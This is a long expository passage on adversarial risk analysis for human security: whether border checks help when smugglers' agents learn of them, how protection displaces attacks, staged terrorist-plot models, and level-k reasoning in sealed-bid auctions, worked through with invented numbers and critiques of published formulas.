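Researchers have also developed diagrams for people who disagree about the structure of their situation. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer give each agent a mental model, which can contain models of the other agents' mental models. In a test against opponents with unknown strategies, programs that used these networks did better than other programs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) arranges such beliefs in a tree, where each node holds what the agent above it believes about another agent. Both approaches can represent an enemy who is wrong about patrol cars, but the force cannot use them to find out whether he is wrong.

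### Does he react only to what the defender has done?

The remaining assumption limits how far ahead the attacker thinks. The defender considers how the attacker will react to each measure. She believes that he may well respond to what she actually does, but that he will not use deception to influence her later decisions in his favour. Ramiah and colleagues call this a *2-step response*.

They think this assumption holds almost automatically at the border, because the agent moves last and can't change the checks the force has already chosen. They admit that it can be "a heroic assumption" when the two sides act at the same time or take turns.

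Even at the border, the fact that the enemy moves last protects the force only from deception in his reaction. He could still have deceived it earlier, because its estimates depend partly on what it saw him do before it made its choice. Suppose he has a fast boat that could carry an agent from port 1 to port 2, and he has kept it out of sight for a year. The force would put q₁₂ too low and might introduce the checks because it believed that he couldn't get round them. A defender who relies on this assumption therefore has to ask whether the attacker could have foreseen her decision, as well as who moves last.

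## When does a defence that the attacker discovers do more harm than good?

The enlarged graph lets the border force work out whether the checks at port 1 are worth having when the agent may hear about them. Ramiah and colleagues do this in symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the enemy is certain to send an agent, and the force estimates the following:

| | Port 1 | Port 2 | Port 3 |
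|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent heads there (q) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Probability that the police there catch him (p) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The checks cost nothing and would raise the 0.7 to 1. The agent hears about them with probability k = 0.9. If he hears about them while waiting outside port 1, he ends up trying port 2 with probability q₁₂ = 0.8 or port 3 with probability q₁₃ = 0.1, and otherwise gives up. An agent outside port 2 or port 3 carries on as planned.

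Without the checks, the police catch an agent with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.53. The checks affect only agents bound for port 1. The 10% of these agents who have not heard about the checks are certain to be caught. The other 90% go elsewhere, and the police catch them with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the checks, the police therefore catch 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of the agents bound for port 1, down from 70%.

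| | Police catch him | He gets in | He gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Checks, and he never hears | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Checks, and he hears with probability 0.9 | 0.278 | 0.668 | 0.054 |

A force that ignored the attacker's reaction would catch 25 fewer agents in every hundred, and 20 more would get in, although it would expect to catch 18 more.

The same steps with symbols give the general result:

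change in detection = q₁ × [k(q₁₂p₂ + q₁₃p₃) + (1 − k) − p₁]

The last term subtracts the captures that the police at port 1 were already making. If the enemy might not send anyone, we must multiply the whole expression by p_Z, the probability that he sends someone.

Ramiah and colleagues give this difference correctly when p_Z is 1. For lower values, their detection formula goes wrong because it is missing brackets. If p_Z were 0.5, it would give a detection probability of 0.224 instead of 0.139. They also call the result the probability of an *undetected* incursion, although the formula adds up probabilities of capture. Reading each p as the agent's chance of getting through doesn't fix the formula, because it would then count agents who walk into perfect checks as successes. The same confusion about what p means causes the error in their rule for which port the agent tries next.

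### How much discovery can the checks survive?

Whether the checks help depends only on the expression in the brackets, since q₁ just scales the result. Setting the brackets to zero gives the highest value of k at which the checks do not reduce detection:

k = (1 − p₁) / (1 − q₁₂p₂ − q₁₃p₃) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

A force that mainly wants to keep agents out should count entries instead:

change in entries = q₁ × [k(q₁₂(1 − p₂) + q₁₃(1 − p₃)) − (1 − p₁)]

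With these numbers, the change in the probability of entry is 0.6 × (0.7k − 0.3), so the checks reduce entries as long as k is below about 0.429. The two limits differ because an agent who goes home adds nothing to the first score but counts as a success in the second. If k is 0.4, the checks lead to 12 fewer captures, 12 fewer entries and 24 more agents who go home in every thousand missions. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the force's main purpose is to capture agents or to keep them out.

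In their 2025 paper on plots, Ramiah and colleagues give the defender a utility that covers both views. She scores 1 if she foils the plot and disables the agent, 0 if the plot succeeds, and some value u_D in between if she foils it but he remains free. At the border, the limit on k then becomes

k = (1 − p₁) / (1 − q₁₂p₂ − q₁₃p₃ − u_D × (1 − q₁₂ − q₁₃))

It rises from 0.375 when u_D is 0 to 0.429 when u_D is 1. If nobody ever gave up, the choice of score would make no difference.

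The limit moves much more with p₁, the detection rate the port has already:

| Detection at port 1 before the checks | Checks raise detection if k is below | Checks prevent entries if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.143 |

If the police at port 1 already catch nine agents in ten, perfect checks would catch only one more in ten, and each time an agent goes elsewhere, the police lose someone they would very likely have caught.

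The force is unlikely to know k exactly, but the change in detection is a straight-line function of k, so only the average of k matters if the other estimates do not depend on it. Suppose the force thinks the enemy is equally likely to have an informer at port 1 or not. If k is 0.9 with an informer and 0.05 without one, its average is 0.475, and the force should leave port 1 alone. If the force could first find out whether there is an informer, it could run the checks only when there is none, in which case they raise detection by 0.156. Since the force expects that half the time, finding out would raise detection by 0.078 on average, nearly half of what the checks could achieve in complete secrecy.

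### Why was he heading for a well-guarded port?

Suppose port 1 had been the least guarded of the three, and agents who heard about the checks never gave up. Then q₁₂ and q₁₃ add up to 1, and q₁₂p₂ + q₁₃p₃ is an average of p₂ and p₃, neither of which is below p₁. The expression in the brackets is therefore at least

kp₁ + (1 − k) − p₁ = (1 − k)(1 − p₁)

This is never negative, so if every agent still tries to enter, free checks at the weakest port cannot reduce detection, however likely the enemy is to hear about them. If some agents give up, detection can fall, but the number who get in still cannot rise, because no other port offers a better chance of entry than the weakest port did before the checks.

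The force could try this by moving the checks to port 2, where it now catches only 20%. Even if every agent who heard about them there then reached port 3, detection would rise from 0.53 to 0.42 + 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) + 0.06 = 0.595, and entries would fall from 0.47 to 0.405.

Free checks can therefore let more agents in only if the enemy was sending agents to a port with better police than the ports they could switch to. This is odd if he cares only about getting them in. An agent has a 30% chance of getting in at port 1 and an 80% chance at port 2. Even an agent already outside port 1 has at least an 80% chance of reaching port 2, and so at least a 64% chance of getting in there. If the enemy knew this, he would send agents to port 2 without waiting for any news. The force needs to know why he doesn't, because the reason affects what the checks will do.

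The agent may be wrong about port 1. *Securing a border under asymmetric information* (Sullivan, Morton and colleagues, 2014) studies a related problem, in which a defender places radiation sensors at border crossings and probably has more accurate estimates of the smuggler's chances than he does. If the agent wrongly thinks port 1 is easy, the force benefits from his mistake until he learns of the checks. This explanation does not fit well with Ramiah and colleagues' suggestion that he knows the detection rates at ports 2 and 3 because he can sample them, since he could also sample port 1. But the discovery would do harm even if he didn't know which of the other two ports was better. If he picked between them at random, and still gave up one time in ten, detection would be 0.316, far below 0.53.

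Or the detection rates may be misleading. Perhaps clumsy agents use port 1 because it is the simplest route, and skilled ones use the others. The police at all three ports might then be equally good, and catch 70% of clumsy agents at any port. If so, the force cannot apply the 20% and 40% rates to agents who switch from port 1. Using 70% instead, the checks lower detection only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51, and reduce entries from 0.47 to 0.44. A force that took the recorded rates at face value would therefore reject checks that reduce entries.

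Another possibility is that the attacker chose port 1 because it is more convenient. Suppose the other ports involve extra trouble for him, and that value is measured in units of one successful entry. He preferred a 0.3 chance at port 1 to a 0.8 chance at port 2, so the extra trouble must lower port 2's value to him by at least 0.5. After the checks, port 2 is therefore worth at most 0.3 to him, and if the trouble lowers its value by more than 0.8, he will go home. An analyst who sets q₁₂ at 0.8 because the roads are good has overlooked the evidence from the attacker's original choice.

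Finally, he may have more to gain at port 1. If it is close to his real target, getting in there might be worth three times as much to him, and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is more than 0.8. Whether the checks do harm then depends on whether the force agrees with him. If it also thinks an entry at port 1 is three times as bad, the expected damage without the checks is 3 × 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.83. With them it falls to 0.668, even though more agents get in, because none of them enter at port 1. If port 1 appeals to him for a reason that doesn't matter to the force, such as a relative who lives nearby, the checks do harm because they let in more agents.

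More generally, a free check can hurt the defender only if the attacker misjudges his chances or his gain is not exactly her loss. Otherwise, the check makes one of his options worse and leaves the rest unchanged, so his best option cannot improve and her loss cannot grow.

### Sites that are too secure

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reached a similar conclusion by equilibrium analysis. Their attacker sees how well each site is protected and attacks the one with the highest expected payoff to him. The defender is unsure how much he values each site. They found that she sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable even if she could protect it better at no cost. In an earlier report of the same title, Bier (2005) explains that a site can be "too secure" because protecting it diverts too much of the risk to other sites.

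Suppose the defender loses 20 if an attack on site 1 succeeds and 100 if an attack on site 2 succeeds. Attacks succeed with probability s at site 1 and 0.5 at site 2. The attacker puts a weight of w on site 1 and 1 − w on site 2, and the defender thinks every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She therefore expects him to choose site 1 with probability s/(s + 0.5).

| Chance that an attack on site 1 succeeds | Probability that he attacks site 1 | Expected loss |
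|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 46 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

Every improvement at site 1 in this table makes the defender worse off, because it moves attacks to the site where they do five times as much damage. Even if each site were worth 100, reducing an attack's chance of success at site 1 from 0.2 to 0 would raise her expected loss from 41 to 50. Bier concludes that a defender should not make one site perfectly secure unless she can do the same for the other. The checks at port 1 break this rule, since they make one port perfect and leave two weak ones open. Bier also says that occasional small attacks may be a sign that a defence is working. Agents who keep turning up at port 1, where the police catch most of them, are a similar sign.

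If the force judges each commander on his own port, the commander at port 1 still has a strong reason to ask for the checks. They lower the probability that the agent gets in there from 0.18 to 0, but raise it at port 2 from 0.20 to 0.55, so the commander at port 2 will soon need checks too. Bier calls this a "security race", and finds that defenders who each protect one site spend more in total than a single defender of all the sites would, because some of their spending only pushes attacks onto each other. One of Bier's examples is the US Postal Service, whose precautions may have moved some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express.

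Bier's model assumes that the attacker sees every defence perfectly, and it leaves out people who are drawn to a target because it is hard, such as some computer hackers. Evidence from car theft suggests, however, that criminals move to other targets when they can tell which ones are protected. Lojack, a tracking device that allows the police to recover most stolen cars, was introduced in some Mexican states on a publicly known set of Ford models. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that this protected those models but left the owners of other cars worse off. The later version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), treats the introduction as plausibly unrelated to other influences on theft, so confounding is less of a worry than with guards posted where people expect trouble.

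In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had the device. Ayres and Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that car theft fell sharply in central cities, and less in the rest of the state, when the device arrived. Both countries' results fit the idea that visible protection moves crime to other targets, while hidden protection reduces it for everyone. They do not show that visible protection increases crime overall. By the argument about the weakest port, that would happen only if the Fords had been harder to steal than the cars that thieves turned to.

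### An agent who fears capture

So far, agents have given up only because the example assigns a fixed probability to their doing so. Under the previous section's second utility function, the agent puts a weight of ρ on getting in and 1 − ρ on not being captured, and tries a port only if his chance of capture there is below ρ. He goes home when that chance is above ρ at every port within reach.

Suppose the agent outside port 1 can reach port 2 with probability 0.8, can reach only port 3 with probability 0.1, and otherwise can reach neither. He looks into the other ports only after he hears about the checks, and the agents at those ports carry on as before. With k at 0.9, the results are:

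| Weight on getting in (ρ) | What he does when he hears | Police catch him | He gets in | He gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | Tries port 2, or port 3 if he must | 0.278 | 0.668 | 0.054 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Tries port 2 or goes home | 0.256 | 0.636 | 0.108 |
| Below 0.2 | Goes home | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The more cautious the agents are, the fewer the force catches and the fewer get in. Against the most cautious agents, the checks prevent as many entries as they would if they were completely secret, but a force that counts only captures would rate this the worst result in the table. Under the 2025 utility, the force would want the checks against such agents only if it valued an abandoned mission at least two thirds as much as a capture.

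However, an agent who went to port 1 knowing that the police there caught 70% of arrivals must have a ρ above 0.7, so a risk of 20% or 40% will not deter him. The force can expect him to go home out of fear only if it thinks he had underestimated the danger at port 1. Otherwise, the agents it most wants to deter have already shown that they will accept a high risk.

Deterring a bold agent means making every port he can reach very dangerous or changing what he stands to lose. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* uses a game-theoretic model of a much larger problem and similarly suggests that the United States would probably have to inspect every container to deter terrorists from smuggling in a bomb, unless it could threaten them with heavy retaliation.

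Bier treats such threats as part of the attacker's *opportunity cost*, which is whatever he gives up by attacking, including foreign aid he might lose. When this cost is low, raising it makes physical protection more valuable, because a little more protection may then deter him. Raising an already high cost makes protection less valuable, because he is unlikely to attack anyway.

### When the enemy keeps sending agents

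Ramiah and colleagues extend the example to an enemy who may send one agent a day. The police introduce the checks on day t and keep them until day T, and their utility is the number of agents they catch. The enemy doesn't find out whether his agents have been caught until the period is over, but each day he has the same chance k of hearing about the checks, and he doesn't forget once he has heard.

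He is still unaware on day s only if he has failed to hear on every day from t to s, which is s − t + 1 days. The probability that he has heard by then is therefore

D_s = 1 − (1 − k)^(s − t + 1)

The published paper begins with a correct sum for the probability that the attacker has discovered the defence, but wrongly simplifies it to 1 − k^(s − t). If k, the daily chance of discovery, is 0.1, the simplified formula gives a probability of 0 on the first day and 0.9 on the second, when the correct values are 0.1 and 0.19. The formula would make a well-kept secret appear to last only one day, and the error grows as k gets smaller.

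The total change in captures adds up the daily changes, each an average over whether he has heard:

p_Z × q₁ × Σ [(1 − D_s)(1 − p₁) + D_s(q₁₂p₂ + q₁₃p₃ − p₁)]

The published formula has a misplaced bracket, so it multiplies the two parts instead of adding them. It also counts the probability of discovery twice, because it includes that probability again in the part that already assumes the attacker has discovered the defence.

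With the numbers from the single mission, an agent every day and a daily k of 0.1, the corrected formula gives:

| Day | Probability that he has heard | Change in captures that day | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 0.34 | +0.01 | +0.29 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| 8 | 0.57 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| 9 | 0.61 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 0.96 | −0.28 | −4.86 |

The checks start to do harm on day 5, when the probability that the attacker has heard about them passes 0.375, the same limit as before. By day 9 the harm has cancelled out the earlier gains. Over 30 days the force catches about 11 agents instead of 16, and between three and four more get in.

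The force would do best to drop the checks after day 4 if the enemy then went straight back to his old habits. But an enemy who has discovered port 2 may well stay there, so even a short trial could do lasting harm. The force also could not rely on its own results to decide when to stop. After a week it would expect to have caught 3.9 agents, compared with 3.7 without the checks, and random variation would hide a difference that small.

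The assumption that the enemy learns nothing from missing agents matters less than it might seem. At the old detection rate, he would lose five agents in a row at port 1 about 17% of the time, so five losses would hardly prove that anything had changed. If the police there had been catching only 20% of his agents, five losses in a row would happen about once in 3,000 tries, and he would soon become suspicious. But an enemy who kept count of his losses would notice that he was losing far more agents at port 1 than at port 2, and would have moved them before the checks began.

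## How is the reaction modelled when an attack unfolds in stages?

The agent at the border has only one decision left to make, but many serious attacks take much longer to prepare. The police can therefore step in at several points, and how the attacker can react depends on how far he has got. Ramiah and colleagues (2025) call such an attack a *plot*, a mission that succeeds only if an agent first completes a series of preparatory phases. Their example is a lone terrorist who must train, choose a target and prepare before he can attack.

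### Phases, tasks and signals

A plot model has three layers. The deepest layer is the phase the agent is in, which the police can rarely see. The middle layer is the set of tasks he needs to complete in that phase, which they see only occasionally. The surface layer consists of signals, which are routine observations that give indirect evidence of the tasks.

The agent's next phase depends only on his present one, so the definition of each phase has to include whatever matters from his past. For instance, he can choose a target before or after he prepares, so preparing with a target and preparing without one are separate phases. The example has six active phases and an inactive one. The agent enters the inactive phase if he abandons the plot, and he never leaves it.

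Ramiah and colleagues make several assumptions about what depends on what:

- Signals are informative about the phase only through the tasks. If the police know exactly what the agent is doing, the signals add nothing.
- Each signal reflects one task, although it may also depend on other signals.
- Tasks can depend on each other and on what happened one time step earlier. Once the police know that, and the phases so far, older tasks and signals are irrelevant.
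- A task that has nothing to do with a phase is as likely in that phase as it would be if the agent were inactive.

For example, suppose the police think a suspect is training with probability 0.2 and inactive with probability 0.8. He is doing a particular task with probability 0.6 if he is training and 0.05 if he is inactive. A signal appears with probability 0.9 if he is doing the task and 0.1 if he is not. The signal therefore appears with probability 0.58 if he is training and 0.14 if he is inactive, and seeing it raises the probability that he is training from 0.2 to 0.51. If an informer then confirms that he is doing the task, the probability rises to 0.75, and the police can disregard the signal.

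The model also needs the probability that the agent changes phase. Let g be the probability that he gives up during a time step, m the probability that he moves on if he does not give up, and rⱼ the probability that phase j is the one he moves to. Then:

- he gives up with probability g
- he stays in the same phase with probability (1 − g)(1 − m)
- he moves to phase j with probability (1 − g) × m × rⱼ

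If g is 0.05 and m is 0.10, then each week the attacker gives up with probability 0.05, stays in his current stage with probability 0.855 and moves on with probability 0.095. The chance that he eventually moves on is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.05), or about 66%. If the same figures apply to training, choosing a target and preparing, he has a 28% chance of reaching the attack phase if nobody intervenes.

### Where the models came from

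The three layers come from *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Criminal Investigations* (Bunnin and Smith, 2019). Bunnin and Smith developed them with several police agencies to follow a single suspect. They used only invented suspects in their examples because they thought using real ones would be unethical.

One of these suspects behaves more and more threateningly over 26 weeks. If the police start 96% sure that he is harmless, they are only 5% sure by the end. But if they start 96% sure that he is in the training phase, they are still 73% sure of it at the end, compared with 11% under the model's standard starting assumptions. The signals are better at showing that he is dangerous than at showing which phase he has reached. This is a problem for police choosing a measure, because stopping a suspect from training achieves nothing if he has already trained.

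Shenvi, Bunnin and Smith (2020), in *A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups*, extended the model to groups by adding a network of who communicates with whom. Their example used simulated data on four suspects over ten weeks. They multiplied five measures of threat, such as the group's progress and how closely its members were in touch, to get a single score. This score passed a warning level of 0.15 in week 7, or in week 3 when they used only the three highest measures. Shenvi and colleagues say that experts would have to set the measures and the warning level for real use.

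Both models describe an idle system. Bunnin and Smith noted that the authorities' actions will influence what suspects do, but left this to later work.

The group's paper *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* describes how police could build libraries of such plot models without revealing secrets. Academics work out the structure from public sources, and the police add confidential information behind a firewall. Much of the structure can be reused because most attacks in a library go through the same general phases.

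### Four kinds of intervention

Ramiah and colleagues sort interventions by the part of the model they act on:

| Intervention | Example | Factors it mainly changes | How the agent may react |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarifying*: the police observe him better | Somebody befriends him and reports to the police | How signals depend on tasks | Ends the friendship or passes on false information |
| *Blocking*: the police make a task harder | They confiscate his passport | The probabilities of the tasks | Completes the phase in another way or hides what he is doing |
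| *Direct*: the police confront him during a phase | They raid a property or tell him they know about the plot | The probabilities of staying, moving on or giving up | Returns to an earlier phase, carries on more secretly or gives up |
| *Disabling*: the police end the plot | They have him extradited | The probability of becoming inactive | Has no effective response |

If the agent does not react, the police only need to replace the factors that the measure changes. If he might react, they also have to add his intent, knowledge and capability, as the border force did. Plot models already contain much of this. The definition of a plot includes his aim, and the police can represent his capabilities by including other tasks that would get him through each phase.

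A clarifying intervention does not by itself change the probability of an attack, because signals do not influence phases. If the police compared measures only by their immediate effect on the plot, they would see no benefit in an informer. To see it, they must also model the later decisions he would help them make.

The line between direct and disabling interventions is less clear than it looks in the table. Ramiah and colleagues' examples of both include telling the agent that the police know about the plot and will arrest him if he continues. He could ignore this warning, so it is disabling only if it works. Extradition is a better example of a disabling intervention, although they accept that he might return illegally.

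A defence may also displace an attack. An agent in the inactive phase has stopped pursuing this plot, but Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that he may switch to another kind of attack. The defender's utility in their example counts the plot as foiled either way, so police who used it to compare measures would overrate any that pushed him into a different attack, much as the commander at port 1 would overrate checks that sent agents to port 2. The police would need to add the other attack to the model, with its own phases and a utility for how much harm it does.

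### When the agent loses one way to train

Suppose the agent intends to train abroad, and the police confiscate his passport on the pretext of an unrelated crime. If he can only follow orders and has no other way to train, he has to give up. In their model, the police set g to 1 for the training phase and change nothing else.

A more resourceful agent will look for another way to train. Ramiah and colleagues expect both g and m to rise in this case, so each week he is more likely to give up but also more likely to move on if he doesn't. They do not explain why m should rise. It might rise if the alternatives are quicker than going abroad, but he could equally lose time by starting again.

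The difference matters. The table continues the earlier example, with g and m changing only in the training phase:

| Agent's reaction | g | m | Chance that he reaches the attack phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police do nothing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 28% |
| He cannot adapt | 1 | Not needed | 0% |
| He adapts, and trains no faster | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% |
| He adapts, and trains somewhat faster | 0.10 | 0.15 | 25% |
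| He adapts, and trains much faster | 0.10 | 0.25 | 30% |

The odds that he finishes training before giving up are m(1 − g)/g. If g doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, confiscating the passport makes an attack more likely when m is above about 0.21. Hurried training may also make him worse at carrying out the attack, which would count in favour of confiscation.

The police must also predict how he will train instead. Suppose he would have gone abroad with probability 0.5 and used two other methods with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Ramiah and colleagues set the first probability to 0 and scale up the others until they add up to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. They describe this as applying Pearl's do operation. But in their graph, the do operation alone would leave the other two probabilities at 0.3 and 0.2, as if everyone who had planned to go abroad stopped training. The scaling therefore adds a prediction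 that he will react by choosing among the remaining methods in the same proportions as before.

The rule works only if the attacker uses exactly one method at a time. If he might combine them, and the other two had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, scaling would lower them to 0.54 and 0.46, even though he now needs them more. An ARA calculation would avoid this by comparing the remaining methods from his point of view, as the border force did with ports 2 and 3.

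As in the border case, Ramiah and colleagues assume that both sides share the causal graph, which they consider extremely plausible for plots. The assumption is plausible for the phases, since any attacker knows he has to prepare before he can attack, but less so for the tasks, because he may know a way to train that the police have not thought of.

### When he realises that the police know

The agent may find out about a measure, which Ramiah and colleagues call *local discovery*, or realise that the police know about his plot, which they call *plot discovery*. If he believes the pretext for taking his passport, he makes only the local discovery. He knows that he can't travel but has no reason to think that anyone is watching him. A direct or disabling intervention will often make both discoveries certain.

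To represent plot discovery, Ramiah and colleagues make two copies of every active phase, one for an agent who is unaware that the police know about the plot and one for an agent who is aware. The example then has twelve active phases instead of six. Within each set of copies, the agent can move between phases as before. He can also move from the unaware copy of a phase to its aware copy, but not back, because he will not forget that the police know.

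The police now need one set of probabilities for an unaware agent, another for an aware one, and the probability that each measure alerts him. This could nearly double their work, but often does not. If they think he will abandon the plot as soon as he realises they know about it, they can set g to 1 in all the aware phases and ignore the other probabilities there. If they think he will carry on regardless, they can copy most of the probabilities from the idle model.

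Between these extremes, they can use ARA. In Ramiah and colleagues' example, the agent's utility is 1 if the plot succeeds, 0 if the police disable him first, and u_A if he abandons the plot and escapes. Suppose he thought carrying on would succeed with probability 0.5 and otherwise end in his arrest. Since he went ahead, u_A must be below 0.5. Suppose also that the police think every value from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely, and that he would put his chances at only 0.1 once he realised they knew. He would then carry on only if u_A were below 0.1, which the police would give a probability of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

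This changes the value of taking his passport. In the third row of the table, he reached the attack phase 20% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that he immediately realises from losing his passport that the police know, and he otherwise behaves as in that row, the figure falls to 0.203 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 15%. However, an aware agent who carries on has shown how determined he is, and he will probably try harder to hide, so the police may learn less about him.

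The agent might also suspect that the police know when they have done nothing. The rate at which agents give up in the idle system already includes those who quit for this reason. As with the bold and cautious agents at the border, the probabilities for the two copies must combine to give that rate.

The police can also lose the chance of an arrest by revealing that they know about the plot. If they raid a property too early, they may find too little evidence to hold the agent, who will then know that they suspect him. Suppose a raid now would certainly make him give up but leave him free, while waiting would lead to his arrest with probability 0.9 and a successful attack with probability 0.1. On the defender's scale from the previous section, foiling the plot while he stays free is worth u_D, so the police should raid now only if u_D is above 0.9. It probably is for an attack that could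 kill many people, since letting one agent go free is a small loss by comparison.

### The passport illustration

Ramiah and colleagues wrote software for plot models and demonstrated it on the terrorist example. They had no experts to supply the probabilities, so they used their own rough estimates, which they say were unsuitable for operational use. The software then simulated the signals such an agent might produce each week.

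They first used these signals to work out which phase he was in. In most weeks, one phase was clearly the most likely. This is an encouraging check on the software, but they used the same model to generate and interpret the signals, which gave it an advantage it would not have with a real suspect.

Ramiah and colleagues then imagined that the police confiscated the agent's passport after the week of 8 January 2024. They used only the signals up to that point to forecast his progress with and without the measure. They modelled his reaction by adjusting the probabilities of the tasks, of moving on and of giving up. Confiscation made him somewhat more likely to become inactive and less likely to remain in training, but they call the effects "relatively minimal".

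The illustration shows that the software can carry a reaction through a model with many phases. It does not test the prediction, because both forecasts come from the model and there is no real outcome to compare them with. A different guess about how readily the agent would give up could have made the effect large, and a big enough rise in m could have reversed it. The example also doesn't include an agent who realises that the police know about his plot, so the aware and unaware phases still lack a numerical demonstration.

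## What if the attacker anticipates the defender, or either side conceals and deceives?

In the border and passport examples, the defender acts first, and the attacker reacts if he finds out. But an attacker who has heard nothing can still guess what she will do. Game theorists call moves *simultaneous* when neither side knows the other's choice before making its own. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) point out in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* that such moves need not happen at the same time.

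The air marshals example is of this kind, so the department has to estimate the terrorists' guess about whether there are marshals on board. That guess may depend on how likely the terrorists think the department believes an attack to be. The department's belief depends in turn on what it thinks the terrorists expect, and so on without end.

Rios and Rios Insua show how to end this regress early. In their example, a department thinks it faces one of two classes of terrorist, Class I with probability 0.8 and Class II with probability 0.2. It knows nothing about how Class II would analyse its decision, so it judges directly that they expect marshals with probability around 0.75. For Class I, it goes a step deeper and uses what they believe about its utilities and its chances of stopping them to work out which choice they would expect it to make. This calculation also needs their view of how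 likely the department thinks an attack is. The department has no information about that, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and goes no deeper.

The simulation gives attack probabilities of 0.84 for Class I and 0.39 for Class II, or 0.75 overall. Using marshals is then worth 74.0, and not using them is worth 45.9.

Rios and Rios Insua add a condition to their stopping rule. If the recommendation depends on the distribution that closes the analysis, the department needs more intelligence before it can rely on the result. In this example, the recommendation does not depend on that distribution. Even if Class I terrorists were certain that marshals were on board, their assumed utilities and beliefs would still lead them to attack about 60% of the time. The overall probability is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and marshals are the better choice whenever it is above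 0.31, so the department did not need to work out the terrorists' guess.

### Reasoning a fixed number of steps deep

In papers from 1994 and 1995, the economists Stahl and Wilson developed a way to describe such chains of reasoning. A *level-0* player does not think about the opponent's reasoning. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) uses the same definitions for bidders.

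Banks and colleagues analyse an auction in which Daphne and Apollo each submit one sealed bid for a rare book. The higher bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. Daphne reasons at level 2, so she assumes Apollo is a level-1 bidder who thinks she bids a random fraction of what the book is worth to her.

In their calculation, Apollo thinks a bid of a dollars will beat hers with probability (a/200)⁹. If the book is worth A to him, he maximises his expected profit:

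(A − a) × (a/200)⁹

This is highest when 9(A − a) = a, so he bids 90% of his value.

Daphne thinks the book is worth between $140 and $200 to her opponent, with $170 the most likely figure and the probability falling evenly on either side. She therefore expects him to bid between $126 and $180, most likely $153. The book is worth $175 to her, and Banks and colleagues give her best bid as $161.67. But their assumptions lead to a best bid of about $156.20, which wins 61% of the time and gives an expected profit of $11.50, compared with $10.26 for the published bid.

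There is also a mistake one level down, and in this kind of reasoning an error at the bottom affects every level above it. Banks and colleagues say that Apollo thinks Daphne's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200, but the formula (a/200)⁹ is correct only if he is sure it is $200. With the stated range, he would bid about $129 on a value of $170 and never more than about $143, so Daphne would have no reason to bid $156.

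Each level also demands more judgement. The defender always needs her own utilities and her own probabilities for the outcomes. In addition, she needs the following:

| How she models the attacker | What she must judge about him |
|---|---|
| Level 0 | How likely he is to choose each option, from records or expert opinion |
| Level 1 | His utilities, his beliefs about outcomes and his guess at her choice |
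| Level 2 | His utilities and beliefs about outcomes, and what he thinks her utilities, her beliefs about outcomes and her forecast of him are |

Moving up from level 1 to level 2 replaces one direct judgement, his guess at her choice, with three that are harder to make.

Thinking further ahead does not always help the defender. In the earlier game with one guard, an unguarded attack destroys 3 at site X or 1 at site Y. Suppose a level-0 attacker attacks X because it is worth more. A level-1 defender guards X, so a level-2 attacker attacks Y. A level-3 defender guards Y, so a level-4 attacker attacks X again. A defender who guards Y because she overestimates a level-0 attacker loses 3. If she thinks he is level 2 with probability r and otherwise level 0, she should guard Y only if r is above 3/4.

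Banks and colleagues cite Stahl and Wilson's finding that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. A defender facing an attacker who stops at level 2 never needs to go beyond level 3. But an organisation with months to plan may reason further. Banks and colleagues think it more natural to stop when there is no more information to use, as Rios and Rios Insua do.

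Banks and colleagues also describe a *mirror* approach that needs no cut-off. Daphne writes down her beliefs about Apollo's value and what she thinks he believes about hers. She then looks for a bidding pattern for each of them, so that each pattern is the best reply to the other. She uses Apollo's pattern as her forecast and chooses the best bid for her own true value. This approach avoids an arbitrary starting point by requiring the two patterns to be consistent, but Daphne has to believe that Apollo reasons his way to the same pair.

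With two bidders, the mirror approach gives the same answer as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The answers can differ when there are three, because Daphne may expect a high bid from the third bidder while thinking that Apollo expects a low one. In the game with one guard, the mirror approach again produces the equilibrium, so the forecast gives the defender no reason to prefer either site.

### When a visible move gives away a secret

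In Rios and Rios Insua's *private information* template, the defender knows something the attacker does not, but the attacker can see what she does. The attacker uses her actions to work out what she is hiding.

In one example, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, but only she knows the split. She can move some of them while the attacker watches, and he then attacks one site. The probability that the attack fails equals the share of resources at that site. If he knew the original split, her best choice would be to leave it unchanged, which would give her a 50% chance of stopping him.

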